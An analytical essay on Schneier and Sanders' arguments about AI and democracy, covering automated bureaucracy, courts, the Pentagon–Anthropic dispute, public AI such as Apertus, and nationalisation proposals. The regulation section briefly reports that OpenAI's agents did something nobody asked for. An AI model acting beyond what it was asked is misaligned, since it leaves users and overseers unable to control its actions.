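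An agency can use AI to deny benefits as easily as to grant them. In 2025 the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, introduced payments for vendors that use AI to reject requests for treatment it considers wasteful. Schneier and Sanders note that an agency could use the same technology to approve necessary care faster.

Sanders worries most about the control that automation gives to the people at the top. He argues that the slowness of human bureaucracy has protected American democracy from authoritarian impulses in the executive branch, and that automated decisions would give an administration "a central button or lever". He saw this danger when people at DOGE, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, said they wanted an AI-first policy in decision-making.

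Grant review shows how this might work. An office in the Department of Health and Human Services hired the data company Palantir to scan all grant applications for conflicts with the administration's directives. Without such a system, the office would need many reviewers to apply the policy, and some might apply it slowly or narrowly. In a June 2026 essay, Schneier and Sanders write that the concern is more about the policy than about the idea that agencies should comply with executive orders. This is hard to reconcile with Sanders' own argument. If human staff protect democracy by slowing bad policies, replacing them does some harm even when the orders are lawful and the software works perfectly.

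But the lever may be harder to build than he fears. According to the same essay, the federal government disclosed 3,611 current or planned uses of AI in April 2026, 70% more than in the last Biden-era list. These uses are spread across many agencies, which may gain power at the centre's expense, as departments did in the large cities Kraemer and Dutton studied.

The disclosure is a weak check. Most entries are about a sentence long, and agencies don't have to consult the public unless they class a use as "high impact", which they do inconsistently. Schneier and Sanders prefer France's Digital Republic Act of 2016, which requires agencies to tell people when they have automated a decision, let them appeal to a human, and open the algorithm to public records requests. Such rules help people contest their own cases, but they would do less to stop a government from changing the instructions for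 everyone.

### Courts

In a book excerpt published in The Preamble, Schneier and Sanders hope that AI will make legal help cheaper. They note that 98% of federal convictions in the United States come from plea bargains, often because defendants lack the money or representation to go to trial. AI could save public defenders time, but it could also become an excuse to give each defender more clients or to leave poor defendants with an ineffective AI lawyer.

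Schneier and Sanders argue that AI could narrow or widen the gap between rich and poor in court, depending on which lawyers improve most. If AI makes junior lawyers as productive as top lawyers, good representation should get cheaper. If top lawyers improve more, the rich gain a larger advantage. Wealthy clients can also pay to search online for grounds to disqualify jurors or to test a case on simulated judges. But they already buy similar services from consultants, so cheap AI versions might help their opponents more.

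A lawyer's letter gets attention partly because its expense suggests that the sender is serious. Once anybody can produce one with a chatbot, the recipient has less reason to worry. A tenant may therefore become able to threaten legal action just as such threats stop working, while cheaper lawsuits let a large landlord file evictions in bulk. One of Schneier and Sanders' suggestions is a court fee that rises as an entity files more suits, which would cost the landlord much more than the tenant.

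AI could make arbitration, in which a private decision-maker settles a dispute outside court, almost instant. Schneier and Sanders imagine businesses taking even minor disagreements to an AI arbitrator and getting an answer in seconds. But they warn that the companies selling this service would have "incentives to favor powerful entities". A large company might bring an arbitrator thousands of disputes and its customer only one, so the arbitrator has more to lose by annoying the company. Schneier and Sanders would let the loser appeal to a human, but this mostly helps people with the time and money to appeal.

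Judges have started using AI on their own initiative. In 2024 the federal judge Kevin Newsom began consulting it about the plain meaning of words in statutes, and judges may have no duty to disclose such use. Schneier and Sanders are open to judges choosing their own tools. They worry more about one company's product dominating the judiciary.

### Friction and legitimacy

Diab mainly criticizes the idea of democracy as an information system, which he finds helpful up to a point but thinks underplays constitutional limits, public reasoning and political equality. Democratic institutions give people somewhere to disagree, compromise and deal with each other as equals. They also need friction. A long public debate or a contentious constitutional case is inefficient, but it is often a sign of a thriving democracy. Eubanks adds that people form their preferences in the process of governing, so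 a government can't simply collect and count them. This also affects who holds power, because a few people could do most to shape everyone's preferences before a system accurately registers them.

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) applies a similar argument to citizens' initiatives, in which voters who collect enough signatures can put a law to a public vote. AI makes it cheaper and faster to draft the law and find people to sign. Altman fears that this will erode the deliberation that made the results legitimate.

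Sanders' argument about bureaucracy depends on the value of friction, so he and Schneier can't dismiss it. But the layers of staff that create this friction also slow down disability payments. Diab reports that Schneier and Sanders want AI compared with existing bureaucracies, which are often opaque, biased or error-prone, rather than with an ideal one. They also acknowledge disasters such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government mistakenly told hundreds of thousands of people to repay benefits.

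That is a reasonable standard for accuracy and speed. But existing bureaucracies also contain people who can object, delay or resign, and a full comparison has to count their loss as a disadvantage of automation. One compromise would be to automate decisions that give people something and have humans make the decisions that take something away. The proposal for disability claims already works like this. The law would need to protect this arrangement, because otherwise an official could make the system refuse claims just by editing its instructions.

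Schneier and Sanders follow the legal scholar Eugene Volokh in arguing that human judges are opaque too, and that people want from them a cogent and consistent justification on valid legal grounds, which language models can now provide. They would allow AI in judging if courts disclose its role, make the criteria transparent, get the parties' consent and offer human review. Diab doubts that such safeguards would maintain public confidence, since people accept a verdict partly because other humans reached it through moral and social judgement. His objection may apply to prison sentences but not to parking fines. Consent looks like the weakest safeguard, at least in private arbitration, where a customer may agree to an AI arbitrator by clicking through a contract she could not negotiate.

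## Who controls the AI, and the proposals to spread that control

The candidates, officials and judges who use AI mostly don't own it. They rent a model from a company, which trained it, decides what it will refuse to do, and can change or withdraw it. A state can forbid the company to sell the model, forbid customers to use it in certain ways, or compel either to act. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI magnifies the power of whoever uses it, but how much power a user gains depends on what the company and the state both allow, and their aims may differ from the user's.

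### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that they also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

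Both sides said openly that their dispute was over who decides. The court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes Anthropic's position that Claude is not ready for safe use in those two areas, and the department's position that the department, "not a private company", must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designations in two courts because the Pentagon had issued them under two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation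 by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

The designation that the appeals court upheld bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic has asked the full court to revisit the decision (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios expected the government to appeal in the California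 case.

The appeals court noted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, so even the American military could use AI only as its supplier allowed. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that this creates too much uncertainty in a system that military operations depend on, though he accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

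But the Pentagon could respond in a way that no ordinary customer can, by shutting the company out of a large market. A tenants' group whose AI system refuses a task can only complain or try a competitor. Contractors who used Claude also lost it over a dispute they had no part in. The appeals court's description of the harm at an earlier stage left out these contractors. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

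In June 2026 the government's power over Anthropic affected many more users. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July. An executive order from the same month called for a "voluntary framework" for government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice. A small campaign that had built its voter outreach on one of the withdrawn models would have lost access to it for almost three weeks through no fault of its own.

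### The feedback loop

Companies also have power over the state, and in Schneier's feedback loop they use it to win laws that protect them. Sanders gave an example in *AI Is a Power Amplifier*. Early in Trump's second term, the administration invited comments on its AI policy, and OpenAI asked for a moratorium on state AI laws, writing that the United States would fall behind China if the government shackled American companies. Sanders said OpenAI's requests appeared in the administration's policy "verbatim". Schneier added that American companies love to talk of an arms race because it means "don't regulate us".

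The company in this example got what it asked for, but its letter may not have been the reason. An administration already hostile to regulation might have proposed a moratorium anyway. The proposal also met resistance in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a moratorium from a budget bill.

The midterm elections of November 2026 are stronger evidence that the loop can fail. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly despite heavy spending, while groups that favour AI safety did well. Strong AI legislation also became much more likely, in the article's assessment, although it would still need President Trump's signature.

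It also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the industry's candidates may have lost for other reasons. Companies can also influence government without winning elections. OpenAI made its request directly to the executive branch, and it can lobby the new Congress too. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the bleakest version of Schneier's view. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, posted after the midterms, he wrote that "as long as money controls politics, very little will get done".

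### Cheap and open models

Diab thinks the book underestimates AI companies. He criticizes its assumption that technological change tends to come from the bottom up, and that AI will therefore spread gradually through institutions and everyday life as the internet did. A small number of firms own the most powerful AI systems, and he writes that their control over infrastructure increasingly rivals that of states. An earlier review, *Rewiring Democracy (But Not Too Much)*, similarly faults the book for mentioning the concentration of power in AI companies only in passing.

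Schneier and Sanders haven't answered Diab directly, but they argue in interviews and essays that the leading companies are not far ahead. The Chinese company DeepSeek found a cheaper way to build a model and published its method. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) write that open-source and Chinese developers are only a few months behind and give their models away. People can run the large models on private clouds or high-end servers, and the small ones on a laptop or phone.

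This answers an important part of the objection, because a user who keeps her own copy of a model doesn't have to worry that its developer will alter or withdraw it, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. But somebody has to keep paying to train new free models. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders suggest that China supports them partly to gain national influence, and a government with that motive could stop.

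The reply also fits poorly with their own warnings. If the best models are "basically commodities", as they write in the essay on nationalisation, owning a leading lab should not confer much power. Yet in a July 2026 essay about data centres, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The fight against AI datacenters is important* (2026), they called the concentration of power and wealth in these companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". Both claims could be true if the companies' power comes mainly from their existing customers, data centres and political spending. But free models would then do less to spread power than the reply suggests.

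### Resistance, regulation and taxes

In their digest of the book for Next Big Idea Club, Schneier and Sanders ask citizens of democracies to do four things:

- Resist inappropriate uses of AI in government and politics, such as facial recognition that automates surveillance.
- Responsibly use AI where it can improve government, for example by translating information or speeding up decisions.
- Reform the technology ecosystem, with more transparency, public oversight and limits on the exploitative use of data.
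- Renovate the systems of government that AI makes vulnerable, such as advertising rules written before deepfakes existed.

Schneier and Sanders offer the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike as a model for organisers. The writers won protection against losing their work to AI and guarantees that they could use it as a tool. But they already had a union that could stop work, which most people affected by AI lack.

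The main proposal for lawmakers is activity-based regulation. In *How to build AI for democracy*, an excerpt from the book, Schneier and Sanders argue that regulators should focus less on a model's size or whether its code is open, and more on the choices of people and organisations. They want rules for companies that develop AI and for campaigners, police and lawyers who use it, with penalties large enough to deter violations. Sanders told Big Think that rules triggered by a model's size or the computing power behind it would require lawmakers to keep up with the technology. DeepSeek showed how much a developer can do with fewer resources, so a threshold that catches the most capable models this year may miss them next year. A ban on police use of facial recognition, by contrast, would apply to any model.

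Activity-based rules work less well when AI does something that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A law can make the company pay for the harm afterwards, but testing the model before release might prevent it. A model's size is a simple but crude guide to whether it needs testing. Lawmakers could use both activity-based rules and rules based on model size.

The excerpt also recommends that governments refuse to buy from vendors who don't follow principles of trustworthy AI. The Pentagon has since used its buying power against a vendor that wanted to keep restrictions on surveillance and weapons. Governments can use procurement to enforce whatever principles they hold, so the value of this recommendation depends on the government that follows it.

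Diab reports that the book also suggests a "tech impact tax" in response to the concentration of economic power. In their June 2026 essay, Sanders and Schneier mention two more specific versions: Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed excise tax on the energy data centres use, and a tax on tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. They call taxation the standard way to share private rewards with the society that made them possible. But a taxed company still decides what its models do, and Schneier and Sanders have a separate proposal for that problem.

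### Public AI and Apertus

Public AI means models that public institutions build and run under democratic control. Schneier and Sanders compare it to a public option in healthcare, in which the government offers its own service and private companies have to match or beat it to win business. National governments could provide such models free or at cost, and states and cities could build their own. Schneier and Sanders distinguish public AI from "sovereign AI", a label that large technology companies often use to sell infrastructure to governments. They write that sovereign AI requires public investment but doesn't guarantee public control.

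Schneier and Sanders' best example is Apertus, a language model that Switzerland's two federal universities of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. According to the book, its developers trained it entirely on data licensed for use with AI, using existing, publicly owned supercomputers that run on hydropower.

Sanders and Schneier concede that Apertus "doesn't seriously compete" with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on performance benchmarks, but say it does far better on transparency, sustainability and compliance with European rules, including copyright. They call it a nascent project and don't claim that it has drawn many users away from the companies.

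That matters because a public option puts pressure on private companies only if their customers might switch. Free models from China already put pressure on prices, and Schneier and Sanders say they are nearly as capable as the leading labs' models. Apertus differs in that its developer has a public duty and no shareholders, and is more open about how it built the model. An agency that translates forms may care more about these differences than about using the most capable model. But a tenant whose landlord uses the latest commercial model in court would probably want that model too, so public AI of this quality seems more likely to improve government than to help weak parties against strong ones.

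A government could spend more to close the gap, but it would have to keep spending because leading models lose their value within months as newer ones appear. Schneier and Sanders reply that the technology does not require developers to constantly retrain models at the largest possible scale. Their reply is reasonable for tasks like translating forms, but less so for a contest in which the other side upgrades its models.

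### From public alternatives to public ownership

In the excerpt from their book, Schneier and Sanders write that spreading control "does not mean eliminating corporate AI". Over 2026 they became more willing to change who owns it.

In June, Schneier and his co-author replied to Senator Bernie Sanders, whose *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock that a sovereign wealth fund would hold for the public. They supported the senator's goals but feared that the fund would give the government a reason to protect the companies' profits. For example, if the public owned a large stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, the fund's managers would want it to sell as many chips as possible. They point to Norway, where they say the state's dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change.

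In their August essay on capitalism, Schneier and Sanders call for companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of developing AI, for adequate taxes on profits, and for strong enforcement of antitrust law. They also want corporations to owe a legal duty to people other than their majority shareholders, though they admit that none of these measures is specific to AI. They criticize popular proposals such as pausing AI research or having the federal government screen frontier models, because these treat a social problem as a technological one.

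Later that month they proposed that the US government nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the financial markets reject them. The part of each company that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. Their computing operations would run like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated charges. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers' pay would follow civil service rates. Schneier's shorter November statement mentions liability, breaking up monopolies, taxes and public AI, but he adds that some of the changes may require "stepping outside the confines of the market system".

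The nationalisation plan is more consistent with the June essay than it seems. A government that owns shares in a profit-seeking company benefits when the company's profits rise, while a public agency has no share price to protect. The plan's condition, that the markets reject the labs, is odder. Schneier and Sanders think this might happen partly because free models are almost as good. If so, the government would be taking over the labs just when owning them gave it the least power over everyone else.

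### Objections to the remedies

Reviewers mostly like the goals. Eubanks expects many readers to sympathise with the book's vision of AI that is broadly capable, widely available, transparent, meaningfully responsive, actively debiased, reasonably secure and non-exploitative. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* calls the same list vague. It questions why AI should be only "reasonably" secure, and whether transparency means every company must let anyone study all its code and data. It also expresses doubt that the US government will enact anything as comprehensive as the European Union's AI Act, and argues that recent events have made some of the recommendations obsolete.

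Schneier partly agrees about the politics. When Big Think asked whether there was enough political will, he answered "In the U.S., no", and pointed to California and the European Union as places that were at least trying. The midterm results suggest he was a little too pessimistic. The charge of vagueness seems fair to the seven principles but less fair to the later essays, since an excise tax on data centres' energy use is specific enough for a legislature to vote on.

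The harder objection is that public ownership could give the same power to a government that wants to concentrate it. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns from the left that public ownership does not guarantee democracy. Schneier and Sanders had already acknowledged in the book that people might not trust their own government to control AI, and that public AI could be used to oppress a country's citizens. They reply that democracies give people more say than corporations do, especially where there is little competition, and that voters can remove a corrupt government.

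This reply works better for a public option than for nationalisation, because the two arrangements leave users with different alternatives:

| Arrangement | Who decides what the model will do | What a user can do if she objects |
|---|---|---|
| Model rented from a company | The company, within the law | Switch to another company |
| Free model on the user's own computer | The user, within the law | Change the model herself, if she has the skill |
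| Public model alongside private ones | A public body | Vote, or switch to a private model |
| Nationalised labs | The government | Vote, or switch to whichever private and free models remain |

Nationalisation could remove the kind of check seen in the Anthropic dispute, where a separate company had set limits on the Pentagon's use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons and could refuse to change them. If Anthropic had been a government agency, the administration could probably have replaced its head and rewritten the limits, much as Nathan Sanders fears an executive could do with an automated civil service. Congress could have objected, but its oversight would have been slower than a refusal built into the model. Voters would have had to wait for the next election, and might not have known that anything had changed.

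Schneier and Sanders could protect their plan against this by making the labs legally independent and writing the most important limits into law. The local and regional ownership of computing that they want would also help, because no single official could then switch it all off or repurpose it. They say much less about who would appoint the people who train the models, which matters more if those people decide what the models refuse to do.
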